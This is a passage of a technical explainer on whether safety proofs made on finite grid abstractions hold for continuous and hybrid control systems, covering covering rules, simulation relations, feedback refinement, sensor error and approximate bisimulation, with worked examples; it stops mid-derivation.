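# Whether safety proofs on discretized models hold in continuous environments

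## What a proof on a finite model says about a continuous system

A safety proof shows that a system can never enter an unsafe state, such as a robot arm striking the person beside it or a tank overflowing. The arm and the water move continuously through infinitely many positions, but many safety proofs are about a finite model, which divides space into cells and time into steps so that a computer can check every case. Whether the conclusion also holds for the continuous system depends on how the model is related to it, and a model that looks reasonable can yield a proof whose conclusion is false for the continuous system.

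### Continuous systems and their controllers

In a continuous system, the state is a list of real numbers, such as position and speed, that changes smoothly under a differential equation. In a hybrid system, the state also jumps. *Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (Kalies, Rivas and Wehbe, 2026) describes such a system by a flow, a guard and a reset. The state follows the flow until it reaches the guard, where the reset gives the next state. In one of the paper's examples, a bouncing ball, the flow is free fall, the guard is contact with the floor, and the reset turns downward speed into upward speed. Jumps complicate approximation because states that start close together can jump at different times. When two balls are dropped from slightly different heights, the lower one is briefly moving up while the other is still falling.

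Software causes jumps too. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank with a valve. The water level falls at between 2 and 4 centimetres per second in one valve position and rises at between 1 and 3 in the other.

A controller reads the state and picks an action, the action changes the state, and the controller reads again. The closed loop is the controller and the system it acts on, analysed together over time. Digital controllers decide only at intervals, and the usual assumption is a zero-order hold, which keeps the chosen action constant until the next decision. The reachable set contains all states the closed loop can visit from a given set of starting states. A safety property requires that the system never enters the unsafe set, so it holds exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set do not overlap. *Taming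 Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) defines the states reachable *at* a given time separately from those reachable at any moment *up to* it.

Discretizing both time and space produces a finite model. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a bounded region of space, a finite set of actions and a successor function, which gives the states the system may occupy one control period later. It then divides the region into a rectangular grid. The resulting finite model, called an abstraction, has one state for each grid cell. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) calls this kind of model a symbolic model because each symbol represents a set of continuous states.

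### Why use a finite model at all

Finite models are attractive because a computer can finish checking them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard technique, model checking, as an exhaustive exploration of everything the discrete model can do. The search ends by either confirming that the property holds or producing a counterexample, a concrete run that violates it.

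No algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid systems in general. In the conference version of their paper, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) located a boundary between the decidable and undecidable cases. Reachability is decidable for automata in which every variable changes at a rate within given bounds, no two variables with different bounds are ever compared, and a variable gets a new value whenever its bounds change. For example, it is decidable for timed automata, whose only variables are clocks that all run at rate 1. Adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can be paused, makes it undecidable.

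A two-counter machine is a simple program that can increment two whole numbers, decrement them and test them for zero, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. The proof by Henzinger and colleagues simulates the machine with a hybrid automaton whose clocks store the counter values. In one version of the construction, the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the clock readings 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Halving the reading adds one to the counter, and doubling it subtracts one. The reading stays within a bounded range but can represent any count, because a positive real number can always be halved again. An algorithm that decided reachability for these automata would therefore also decide halting, so no such algorithm exists.

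A neural-network controller is also enough to make reachability undecidable. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) built a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that computes one step of a two-counter machine. The physical side of their closed loop only takes the network's output as its next state.

Some recent work addresses the fair objection that no real tank stores a number in the fortieth binary digit of its water level. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, studies systems in which arbitrarily small perturbations do not change which points are reachable. Reachability is decidable for these systems. If the tolerated perturbation shrinks no faster than a certain exponential rate, and the dynamics are well-behaved, the problem needs only a polynomial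 amount of memory. Blanc also proves that it is among the hardest problems solvable with that much memory, which probably means exponential running time in the worst case. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, restrict the language of specifications so that a claim cannot depend on an exact boundary, and show that every true claim of the form "the system can reach this target" then has a proof. This restriction excludes little of practical use, because a controller can check that a measured value is within 0.1 of some number but not that it equals the number exactly.

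None of this gives engineers a fast general procedure, and nobody knows in advance whether a given system is robust. So the grid remains attractive, and the question is what engineers give up by using it.

### A false proof by rounding

In a simple unstable system, the state $x$ doubles at each step. The safety property is that $|x| \le 1$ always holds.

If we round each state to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the grid point 0 stands for every state between −0.25 and 0.25. Twice 0 is 0, so in the rounded model this cell leads only to itself. Model checking therefore gives a proof that a system starting there is always safe. But 0.2 lies in that cell, and the real map takes it to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.6, which is outside the safe region. Every state in the cell except 0 eventually escapes.

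A finer grid does not help much. With a spacing of 0.001, the cell around 0 still maps to itself, and a state at its edge escapes in 11 steps. With a spacing of 0.000001, it escapes in 21. Each thousandfold refinement adds ten steps before the proof fails, but the proof is supposed to cover infinitely many.

Hsu proposed this kind of model in the 1980s under the name of cell mapping. *Cell mapping description for digital control system with quantization effect* (2007) describes the simple variant, which follows the centre point of each cell for one step and records the cell where it lands as the only successor. The method was meant to find periodic motions and the regions from which the system settles into them. The model is often good enough to show the overall behaviour, but it is not enough for a safety proof because it has no transitions for states other than the centre of each cell.

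Ordinary arithmetic on a computer has the same defect. A variant of the doubling map keeps only the fractional part of $2x$, which deletes the first binary digit and shifts the rest one place to the left. The true map is chaotic, but *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out that a random starting value in the statistics software R has 32 binary digits, so after 32 steps the simulation has no digits left and stays at zero. Less extreme maps degrade more slowly, but *Spatial discretizations of generic dynamical systems* (2016) describes how small round-off errors can accumulate until the discretized trajectory bears little resemblance to the true one.

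It is better to think of the rounded model as a different system that resembles the original. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2020) study such systems in *Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding*. A bounded region contains only finitely many rounded points, so some questions that are open for exact linear systems become solvable after rounding. Other questions get harder. For example, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether an exact linear system ever reaches a given point, but with rounding at every step, this problem is, for a large class of these systems, as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. The rounded model is the right one for a device that rounds its state at each step, but a ball or a tank does not do this.

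### Covering the whole cell

The repair is to ask where the whole cell can go. In the rule that Brorholt and colleagues use, one first collects every state that the system may occupy one step after starting anywhere in the cell $C$ and taking the action $a$. Call this set the image of the cell, $\delta(C,a)$. With $D$ ranging over the cells of the grid, the successors of $C$ are then

$$\mathrm{Succ}_a(C) = \{\, D : D \text{ overlaps } \delta(C,a) \,\}$$

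A cell leads to every cell that its image touches. The abstraction then includes every transition the concrete system can make, and possibly more, which is what it means for an abstraction to be sound. Here are both constructions for the doubling map, with cells numbered outward from 0:

| Cell | States in it | Image under doubling | Successor by rounding | Successors by covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
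| −1 | −0.75 to −0.25 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −2 | −3, −2, −1 |
| 0 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

To find the safe cells, begin with those that lie wholly inside the safe region. These are −1, 0 and 1, since cell 2 runs from 0.75 to 1.25 and sticks out. Then delete any cell that can lead outside the remaining collection, and repeat until nothing changes. Cell 1 can lead to cell 3, so it goes, and cell −1 goes by symmetry. Cell 0 can lead to cell 1, which is no longer there, so cell 0 goes too. Nothing is left. The false proof has disappeared, and no refinement brings it back: at any spacing cell $k$ leads to cells $2k-1$ to $2k+1$, so there is always a path from 0 to 1 to 3 to 7 and on out of the safe region. (With a choice of actions, a cell survives as long as at least one action keeps it inside the collection.)

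Covering can also prove safety. If the map halves the state instead of doubling it and the grid stays the same, cell 0 leads only to itself, and cells 1 and −1 each lead only to themselves and cell 0. No transition leaves these three cells, so they form a closed family. Kalies and colleagues give the general argument that the true image of a cell lies inside the union of its successors, so if the family contains all its cells' successors, the true map can never carry a state out of it. This time the proof is correct, and every start between −0.75 and 0.75 is safe forever.

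For most differential equations, nobody can compute the image of a cell exactly. *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (2017) instead follows the centre of the cell for one time step, computes a radius large enough to contain wherever the rest of the cell may have gone, and keeps every cell that the resulting box touches. The added radius is the only difference from cell mapping. For doubling, the centre 0 stays at 0 and the half-width 0.25 grows to 0.5, which reproduces the middle row of the table.

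The abstraction can raise false alarms. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) states that if the abstraction is safe then the concrete system is safe, but an unsafe abstraction proves nothing about the concrete system. In the doubling map, for example, the state 0 stays put forever, but the abstraction cannot show it. This is a small loss, because if the map were $2x + 0.000001$ instead, a system starting at 0 would escape in twenty steps. Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, argues that little is gained by settling such borderline cases, and gives a method, also built on over-approximation, that reaches an answer in all the others.

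Other false alarms do cause problems. Brorholt and colleagues consider an oscillator whose trajectories circle the origin, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. Any trajectory that starts outside the disc stays outside it. Yet on a grid with cells of width 1 and a control period of 1.2, every cell contains a state that leads to a cell already marked unsafe, so the deletion procedure leaves no safe cells. A finer grid may help but takes more computing time. Changing coordinates works better. With angle and radius as the axes, the radius stays constant along each trajectory, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one and a coarse grid is enough.

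### Four separate questions

A proof on a grid can fail the continuous system in several ways, and a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

A safety proof on a finite model carries over to the continuous system if the finite model includes all of the continuous system's behaviour. Covering every state within a computed radius meets this condition, provided the radius is large enough, but rounding states to grid points does not. A simulation relation formalizes the condition by pairing concrete and abstract states so that the abstraction can match every concrete step.

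Many abstractions guarantee only that matched trajectories of the finite model and the continuous system stay close. Pola and Tabuada require the outputs of the two systems to stay within a chosen precision ε of each other, so the proof must keep the model at least ε away from the unsafe set. An initial gap of 0.01 between trajectories shrinks if the dynamics halve it at each step, but exceeds 10 after ten steps if they double it, in which case no fixed margin is enough.

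Brorholt and colleagues note that their guarantee applies at discrete points in time. A car at 20 metres per second travels two metres between decisions a tenth of a second apart, and a model that records the car's state only at those decisions doesn't represent the motion in between.

The continuous model may not match the physical system. Its equations are themselves a simplification, and Neumann remarks that in engineering it may be unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge of them. Suppose the equation halves the state at every step, but a worn part in the actual machine lets the state grow by one per cent at each step instead. The proof for the halving map is still valid, but the machine, started at 0.2, leaves the safe region on step 162.

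## Relations between the two models that preserve safety

The covering rule gives a sound abstraction for one way of building a finite model. A more general test compares any two models step by step. It also shows what can go wrong when engineers design a controller on the finite model and then run it on the continuous system.

### Matching every step

A transition system is a possibly infinite set of states, some of them starting states, with labelled transitions between states. Pola and Tabuada turn a differential equation into a transition system by fixing a time step τ and adding a transition from $p$ to $q$ whenever a trajectory goes from $p$ to $q$ in exactly time τ. A grid with its successor cells is also a transition system, so the concrete system and the abstraction are the same kind of object.

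Let $R$ be a set of pairs $(x_1, x_2)$, each made up of a concrete state and an abstract state. $R$ is a simulation relation, and the abstraction simulates the concrete system, if three conditions hold:

1. Every concrete starting state has an abstract starting state as a partner.
2. An unsafe concrete state has only unsafe abstract states as partners.
3. If $(x_1, x_2) \in R$ and the concrete system can step from $x_1$ to $x_1'$, then the abstraction can step from $x_2$ to some $x_2'$ with $(x_1', x_2') \in R$.

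(The usual definition requires partners to have equal outputs. Condition 2 is the part of this that safety needs.)

To prove that safety carries over, suppose the concrete system has a run that ends in an unsafe state. By condition 1, the run's first state has an abstract starting state as a partner. By condition 3, the abstraction can match each step of the run by moving to a partner of the new concrete state. The run's last state is unsafe, so by condition 2 its abstract partner is unsafe too. So if the abstraction has no unsafe run, neither does the concrete system.

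If instead the concrete system can match every step of the abstraction, an unsafe abstract run corresponds to a real one, but a safe abstraction doesn't prove that the concrete system is safe, because the abstraction may lack some of its steps. The rounded doubling map from the previous section is a model of this kind. Doubling a multiple of 0.5 gives another multiple of 0.5, so every step of the rounded model is also a step of the real map, but no run of the model corresponds to the real run from 0.2 to 1.6. Even a model with no transitions meets this condition, and it is trivially safe.

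If the same relation is a simulation in both directions, it is a bisimulation. The concrete system is then safe if and only if the abstraction is, so there are no false alarms.

### Which systems have an exact finite model

A finite bisimulation would be ideal, and some classes of systems have one. Pola and Tabuada trace the search for such classes to Alur and Dill's work on timed automata in the 1990s. The guards of these automata compare clock readings only with whole numbers, so two states are equivalent if their clocks have the same whole-number parts and will reach their next whole numbers in the same order. With two clocks below 1, the readings (0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) are equivalent because the second clock reaches 1 first in both cases, but (0.6, 0.3) is in a different class. Once a clock has passed the largest number in any guard, its exact reading no longer matters, so the number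 of classes is finite. Matching steps from equivalent states may take slightly different amounts of time.

O-minimal hybrid systems allow much richer flows but only simpler jumps. Their flows, guards and safe sets must come from a family of formulas that can only divide the real line into finitely many points and intervals, which prevents a trajectory from crossing a boundary infinitely often. Each jump also resets the state to a value that does not depend on the previous state.

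Most systems fall outside these classes, and the doubling map shows why. States between 0.5 and 1 leave the safe region $|x| \le 1$ after one step, states between 0.25 and 0.5 after two, and states between 0.125 and 0.25 after three. Two states with the same partner in a bisimulation must leave after the same number of steps. The doubling map therefore has no exact finite model, because it needs infinitely many abstract states.

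Approximate bisimulation lets matched outputs differ by up to ε, but this tolerance is not enough for unstable systems. Pola and Tabuada prove that the equation $\dot{x} = x$ has no approximately bisimilar model, even one with countably infinitely many states. There are more real numbers than abstract states, so two different starting points must match the same abstract state, and their trajectories must then match the same abstract run. With ε = 0.1 and a time step of 1, trajectories that start 0.001 apart are more than 0.2 apart after six steps, so no abstract output can be within ε of both.

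A one-way relation is much easier to establish. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) constructs a finite over-approximating model for any smooth control system, as long as the state stays in a bounded region. The construction needs only a bound on how far two trajectories can separate in one time step, and it adds a transition to every grid point the bound allows. The paper's example is a vehicle that must reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and whose dynamics do not satisfy the stability condition that earlier methods needed.

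### When a controller has to choose

Verification only requires the abstraction to include everything that can happen in the continuous system. Controller synthesis requires more, because after the controller picks an action, a disturbance such as a gust of wind affects the outcome. Plain simulation and bisimulation treat the action and the disturbance alike, so a plan made on the abstraction can depend on a favourable disturbance.

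Pola and Tabuada illustrate this with a state between 0 and 2 that moves towards the product $uv$ of a control $u$ (between 1 and 2) and a disturbance $v$ (between 0.4 and 1). The abstraction has three states, one for each of the overlapping cells 0 to 0.6, 0.4 to 1.6 and 1.4 to 2. It is bisimilar to the concrete system up to a tolerance of 0.6. The task is to start at 0 and be out of the lowest cell one time unit later. The abstraction has two ways of doing this, corresponding to $u = 1$ and $u = 2$, both with $v = 1$.

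| Control $u$ | Disturbance $v$ | State after one time unit | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.865 | middle |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.346 | lowest |
| 2 | 1 | 1.73 | highest |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.692 | middle |

(These numbers fit $\dot{x} = -2x + 2uv$, which the paper prints without the 2 before $uv$.) Unlike $u = 1$, the choice $u = 2$ works for every disturbance, but the bisimulation does not distinguish between them.

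Alternating simulation fixes this by separating the two roles. For every pair $(x_1, x_2)$ in $R$ it requires

$$\forall u_2 \;\; \exists u_1 \;\; \forall x_1' \;\; \exists x_2' : \quad (x_1', x_2') \in R$$

Here $u_2$ ranges over the actions available in the abstraction at $x_2$, and $u_1$ is an action available to the concrete system at $x_1$. For every state $x_1'$ that can result from $u_1$, the abstraction must have a transition under $u_2$ to a partner $x_2'$. Because $u_1$ comes before $x_1'$ in the formula, the same $u_1$ must work for all outcomes. In the example, $u = 1$ no longer matches an abstract action that leads only to the middle cell, because the outcome 0.346 lies outside that cell.

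The safety argument then holds as before. At each step the controller looks up the abstract action and applies a matching concrete action, and the resulting pair is again in $R$. In *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) credit Alur and colleagues (1998) with proving that this works for every abstract controller. If each action has only one possible outcome in both models, plain and alternating simulation coincide.

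### Two defects of the refined controller

Alternating simulation guarantees that a concrete controller exists, but that controller may be impossible to build. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives two reasons for this.

One problem is that the controller may need the exact state of the plant (the system under control), but in practice it often receives only the cell containing that state. Reissig and colleagues show this with a plant that has three states and two inputs. In the version below, the abstract state A stands for plant state 1 and B for plant states 2 and 3.

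| Current state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant state 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant state 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Plant state 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Abstract state A | A | A |
| Abstract state B | A | B |

This is an alternating simulation. When the abstraction goes from B to A on input 0, the plant can do the same from state 3 with input 0 and from state 2 with input 1. When the abstraction stays in B on input 1, the plant can also stay, with input 1 in state 3 and input 0 in state 2.

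The abstract controller that always chooses 0 in B leaves B in one step on the abstraction. To do the same on the plant, the refined controller must use input 1 in state 2 and input 0 in state 3. If it receives only the fact that the state is in B, it can't distinguish the two and must treat them alike. Always using 0 keeps the plant in state 2 forever if it starts there, and always using 1 keeps it in state 3 forever if it starts there. If B were a region that a robot had to clear within one step, the robot could still be in B after that step, even though the proof on the abstraction is correct.

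The other defect appears when cells overlap, so that a plant state can have several partners. *Memoryless concretization relation* (Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the plant must go from state 1 to state 5 while avoiding an obstacle at state 3. It passes through state 2, which has two abstract partners, $b$ and $c$. The abstract controller uses an action α in both. In $b$ this action stands for plant input 0, which leads to the target, but in $c$ it stands for input 1, which leads into the obstacle. The abstract route passes through $b$ and never $c$, but a controller that uses only the plant's current state may choose $c$ as the partner and apply input 1.

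To avoid this, the controller must track the current abstract state by running the abstraction alongside the plant. Reissig and colleagues note that an abstraction can have millions of states and billions of transitions, which is often too much for a practical controller. If the cells do not overlap, each plant state is related to only one abstract state, and this problem does not arise.

### Feedback refinement relations

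Reissig and colleagues remove both defects by putting stricter conditions on the relation. Let $Q(x_1)$ be the set of abstract partners of the plant state $x_1$, which must not be empty. Write $U_1(x_1)$ and $U_2(x_2)$ for the available inputs, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the sets of possible next states. $Q$ is a feedback refinement relation if every pair of partners satisfies

$$U_2(x_2) \subseteq U_1(x_1)$$

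$$Q(F_1(x_1, u)) \subseteq F_2(x_2, u) \quad \text{for every } u \in U_2(x_2)$$

The first condition ensures that the plant can apply any input available in the abstraction. Unlike alternating simulation, the second condition requires the plant and abstraction to use the same input $u$. It also requires the abstraction to have a transition to *every* abstract state related to the plant's next state, whereas alternating simulation requires only one such transition.

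When each state is paired with the grid cell that contains it, the second condition is the covering rule from the previous section, applied to each input separately. In the three-state example, this requires transitions from B to both A and B under each input. The proof for the abstract controller that seemed to leave B in one step therefore no longer holds.

With such a relation, engineers can connect the abstract controller to the plant through only a quantizer, which converts each measured state into a cell. Reissig and colleagues prove that every run of the plant under this controller then has a matching run of the abstraction under the same controller. They also prove the converse, that if the connection works for every abstract controller, then $Q$ must be a feedback refinement relation. To see why, suppose the input $u$ can take the plant from cell $C$ to cell $D$, but the abstraction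 has no such transition. Then a controller that uses $u$ in $C$ can produce a step on the plant that it never produces on the abstraction. A weaker relation may be enough for one specific controller, since it may never use $u$ in $C$.

For a safety property, only cells wholly inside the safe region count as safe, as before, and Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*, use the same rule. As an example, add an actuator to the doubling map:

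$$x' = 2x + u, \qquad u \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

On the same grid with spacing 0.5, cell 0 runs from −0.25 to 0.25 and cell 1 from 0.25 to 0.75. A controller that uses $u = 0$ in cell 0, $u = -1$ in cell 1 and $u = 1$ in cell −1 maps each of these cells to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which touches only the same three cells. All three lie inside the safe region $|x| \le 1$, so the controller keeps this unstable system safe forever while receiving only the cell number.

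Each cell here has only one safe action, but in other cases there are often several. Meyer and colleagues point out that any way of choosing among them is safe, so the controller can choose actions that save energy or avoid jerky movements. Shields for learning agents also let the agent choose among the safe actions.

### Measurement error

Suppose the sensor in this example can be wrong by up to 0.05. A state of 0.23 may then give any reading from 0.18 to 0.28, so the quantizer may report cell 0 or cell 1. Reissig and colleagues handle this by replacing $Q$ with $Q \circ P$, where $P(x)$ is the set of readings possible in state $x$. The state 0.23 is then related to both cells, and the design must work for either.

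In effect, each cell grows by 0.05 on both sides, so cell 1 now covers the states from 0.2 to 0.8. The input −1 moves these states to between −0.6 and 0.6, and the next reading lies between −0.65 and 0.65, which is still within the three cells. Cells 0 and −1 give the same range, so the proof still holds. It holds for errors up to 1/12, or about 0.083.

Reissig and colleagues show that counting sensor error as extra noise in the plant's motion can give a false proof. Their example plant has four states, and the sensor can confuse two of them, $b$ and $c$. In the noisy-motion model, a controller that uses input 1 in $b$ and input 0 in $c$ always reaches the target, because the noise moves the plant but the controller still reads the resulting state correctly. On the actual plant, the sensor may report $b$ every time the state is $c$, so the controller keeps applying input 1 and the plant stays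 at $c$ forever.

Measurement error also makes overlapping cells unavoidable. However small the error, states close to a boundary are related to two cells. Reissig and colleagues conclude that a design method that assigns exactly one cell to each state cannot be robust to measurement error.

### The price of soundness

A sound abstraction may contain spurious transitions, which the concrete system cannot make. Many arise because software encloses the image of a cell in a box. Calbert (2024), in *Abstraction Relations over Dynamical Systems*, notes that this box may overlap cells that no trajectory from the original cell enters, and that a tighter box takes longer to compute.

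Even with exact images, an abstraction can have runs that the system does not. Suppose each step reverses the sign of the state, so that $x$ becomes $-x$. The distance from 0 never changes, so every start with $|x| \le 10$ is safe. Suppose also that the cells have width 1, with boundaries at −1.75, −0.75, 0.25, 1.25, 2.25 and so on. The cell from 0.25 to 1.25 maps to the interval from −1.25 to −0.25, which overlaps the cell from −1.75 to −0.75. That cell maps to the interval from 0.75 to 1.75, which overlaps the cell from 1.25 to 2.25. The abstraction can therefore move one cell outward every two steps until it leaves the safe region, even though no single state can make both steps in a row. As a result, the deletion procedure removes every cell, and the proof fails.

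In this case a finer grid helps. Cutting each cell in half makes the boundaries symmetric about 0, so each cell maps onto its mirror image and the proof succeeds. But refinement takes much more computation in higher dimensions. With 100 divisions per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 cells and a six-dimensional one has a trillion.

In controller synthesis, extra transitions can also eliminate controllers that would have worked. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues added the transitions that their obstacle example needed for a memoryless controller, which reduced the abstract problem from two solutions to one. The lost solution corresponds to a controller that works for the plant and uses input 0 in states 1 and 2.

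In an example from Calbert's thesis, a controller has to move a point on a line segment to 0 and can shift it by any amount that keeps it on the segment. A controller that knows the position $x$ can shift the point by $-x$ and arrive in one step. Suppose the segment is then divided into three cells (the negative numbers, 0 and the positive numbers). A feedback refinement relation requires the same shift for the whole cell, and no single shift takes every positive number to 0, so no solution is left. The memoryless concretization relation solves the problem by letting the input vary within a cell, but the controller then needs the exact position, so the best relation depends on what the controller can measure.

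The doubling map with an actuator shows that a safety proof can fail even when the system is far from danger. If the sensor error is 0.1 instead of 0.05, cell 1 stands for the states from 0.15 to 0.85, and after the input −1 the next reading may be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8. This range touches cell 2, which extends outside the safe region. The same happens from cells 0 and −1, so the deletion procedure removes all three cells and no proof remains.

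Yet a controller that uses −1 for readings above 0.25, 1 for readings below −0.25 and 0 otherwise is safe from any start between −0.7 and 0.7. When it uses 0, the true state is within 0.35 of zero, so the next state is within 0.7 of zero. When it uses −1, the true state is between 0.15 and 0.7, so the next state is between −0.7 and 0.4. The case of 1 is symmetric, so the state always stays within 0.7 of zero.

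A finer grid of readings does not help here, because the abstraction keeps only the latest reading. A reading of 0.8 is compatible with a true state of 0.9, so the abstraction has to include that state, although the controlled system never reaches it from these starting states.

Showing that a system is dangerous requires a run of the concrete system that enters the unsafe set. Calbert notes that simulation can produce such a run, but finding none does not prove the system safe, because simulation cannot try all of the infinitely many possible trajectories.

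## How far the continuous system can drift from its abstraction

A covering abstraction avoids false proofs by adding transitions. The rounded model behind the false proof for the doubling map has far fewer transitions, about one for each grid point and action. It can still support a valid proof if the continuous system stays within a known distance of it. The proof then has to show that the model stays at least that far from the unsafe set.

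### Matching up to a distance ε

Approximate bisimulation makes this idea precise. Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems*, credit it to Girard and Pappas (2007). A relation $R$ between concrete and abstract states is an ε-approximate bisimulation if every pair $(x, q)$ in it meets three conditions:

1. The outputs of $x$ and $q$ are at most ε apart.
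2. If the concrete system can step from $x$ to $x'$ under some action, the abstraction can step from $q$ under the same action to some $q'$ with $(x', q') \in R$.
3. If the abstraction can step from $q$ to $q'$ under some action, the concrete system can step from $x$ under the same action to some $x'$ with $(x', q') \in R$.

Every starting state of either system must also have a partner among the starting states of the other. When ε = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation. Below, the output is the state itself.

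A safety proof can be transferred by shrinking the safe set by ε, which means keeping only the points that remain in the original set after any move of length up to ε. Every concrete run has a matching abstract run that stays within ε of it at each step. If every abstract run stays in the shrunken set, every concrete run is therefore in the original safe set at the matched times. This argument does not yet cover the times between them.

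That argument does not use condition 3, which limits false alarms. If the abstraction has a run that ends more than ε outside the safe set, the concrete system has a matching run that is also unsafe. Only abstract runs that end within ε of the boundary leave it unclear whether the concrete system is safe.

*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) applies the same rule to controllers. It first computes a controller that keeps the abstraction in the shrunken set. In a concrete state $x$, the real controller may then use any action that the abstract controller allows in any partner of $x$. Such an action leads to a state that also has a partner in which the abstract controller has a safe action, so the real controller always has an action available.

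An older method runs the abstraction alongside the plant and applies the abstraction's actions to the plant. Girard points out that if the abstraction is deterministic, this leaves essentially no feedback. The controller chooses each action without measuring the plant's state, so it can't correct for disturbances that the model left out.

Shrinking the safe set makes the controller more cautious than necessary, but only by a known amount. Girard proves that if the abstract controller is the most permissive one, the real controller allows every action that the best possible controller would allow for a safe set shrunk by 2ε. But if the safe set is less than 2ε wide in some direction, it shrinks to nothing and the method finds no controller.

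### How rounding errors build up

Suppose one step of the system multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most $a$, and the model then rounds its state by at most η. If $e_k$ is the distance between the system and the model after $k$ steps, then

$$e_{k+1} \le a\,e_k + \eta$$

Rounding the starting state gives $e_0 \le \eta$, so $e_k \le \eta\,(1 + a + \dots + a^k)$. If $a$ is less than 1, this sum never exceeds $\eta/(1-a)$. Here is the bound for the map that halves the state, on a coarse grid, and for the map that doubles it, on a much finer one:

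| Steps | Halving, η = 0.25 | Doubling, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.511 |
| 9 | 0.4995 | 1.023 |

The error never exceeds 0.5 for the halving map. For the doubling map, the bound passes 1 after nine steps, and by then it is useless for a safe region of $|x| \le 1$.

The bound of 0.5 is the best possible. On a grid with spacing 0.5, halving 0.5 gives 0.25, which is equally close to 0 and 0.5, so the model includes both as successors of 0.5. One of its runs therefore stays at 0.5 forever. The real system, started at 0.25, goes to 0.125, 0.0625 and on towards 0, and the gap between this run and the real system takes exactly the values in the table.

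Even so, this coarse model is enough to prove that every start in the region $|x| \le 1$ is safe. Shrinking the region by 0.5 leaves the grid points −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the model never moves off them. Every state in the original region is within 0.5 of one of these points, so the proof covers every start. On the same grid, the covering rule proved safety only for starts between −0.75 and 0.75.

With the doubling map, a proof for a limited number of steps is still possible, but it needs a very fine grid. To keep the error below 0.1 for 20 steps, η must be less than 0.00000005, which takes about 21 million grid points between −1 and 1. When $a$ is exactly 1, as for a frictionless oscillator (in suitable coordinates), each step adds η to the error. With a rounding error of 0.001, the total then reaches a margin of 0.1 in about a hundred steps.

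### Incremental stability

For the error to stay bounded forever, the gap between trajectories has to shrink. A system is incrementally stable if any two trajectories under the same inputs converge to each other, at a rate that depends only on their initial distance. Ordinary stability means convergence to a particular resting point. The two properties are equivalent for a linear system with a resting point, but an incrementally stable system that keeps switching between modes may never come to rest.

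The usual way to prove incremental stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system runs. Here it is a function $V(x, y)$ of two states that acts as a measure of the distance between them:

$$\underline{\alpha}(|x-y|) \le V(x,y) \le \overline{\alpha}(|x-y|), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} \le -\kappa V$$

The functions $\underline{\alpha}$ and $\overline{\alpha}$ are zero at zero and increase without limit, and κ is a positive decay rate. Over a time τ, $V$ falls to at most $e^{-\kappa\tau}$ times its starting value. For the equation $\dot{x} = -x + u$, the difference $d$ between two trajectories with the same input $u$ satisfies $\dot{d} = -d$, so $V = |x - y|$ works with κ = 1. Angeli (2002) proved that every incrementally stable system of the kind Girard and colleagues use as a single mode has such a function.

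Switching between stable modes can destroy stability. Girard and colleagues give an example with two modes in the plane that each spiral inward. If a controller switches between them every time unit, the gap between two trajectories can grow by about 12 per cent per cycle. A single $V$ that decreases in all modes rules this out. Without one, a separate $V$ for each mode and a minimum time between switches are enough.

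### Choosing the grid for a given precision

The main theorem of Girard and colleagues gives the grid size for any desired precision ε and time step τ. Their grid has a point within η of every state, and in the model a grid point $q$ leads to every grid point within η of where the trajectory from $q$ arrives after time τ. They also need a function γ that limits how much rounding can change $V$:

$$|V(x,y) - V(x,z)| \le \gamma(|y-z|)$$

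On a bounded region this holds for any continuously differentiable $V$. If all modes share the same $V$, the model is approximately bisimilar to the sampled system with precision ε whenever

$$\eta \le \min\left\{ \gamma^{-1}\big((1-e^{-\kappa\tau})\,\underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)\big),\ \overline{\alpha}^{-1}\big(\underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)\big) \right\}$$

The proof pairs $x$ with $q$ whenever $V(x,q) \le \underline{\alpha}(\varepsilon)$. The lower bound on $V$ then implies that $x$ and $q$ are within ε of each other, which is condition 1.

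Now let both states evolve for a time τ in the same mode. The concrete state arrives at $x'$ and the trajectory from $q$ arrives at some point $z$, which the model rounds to a grid point $q'$. The decay of $V$ and the limit on rounding give

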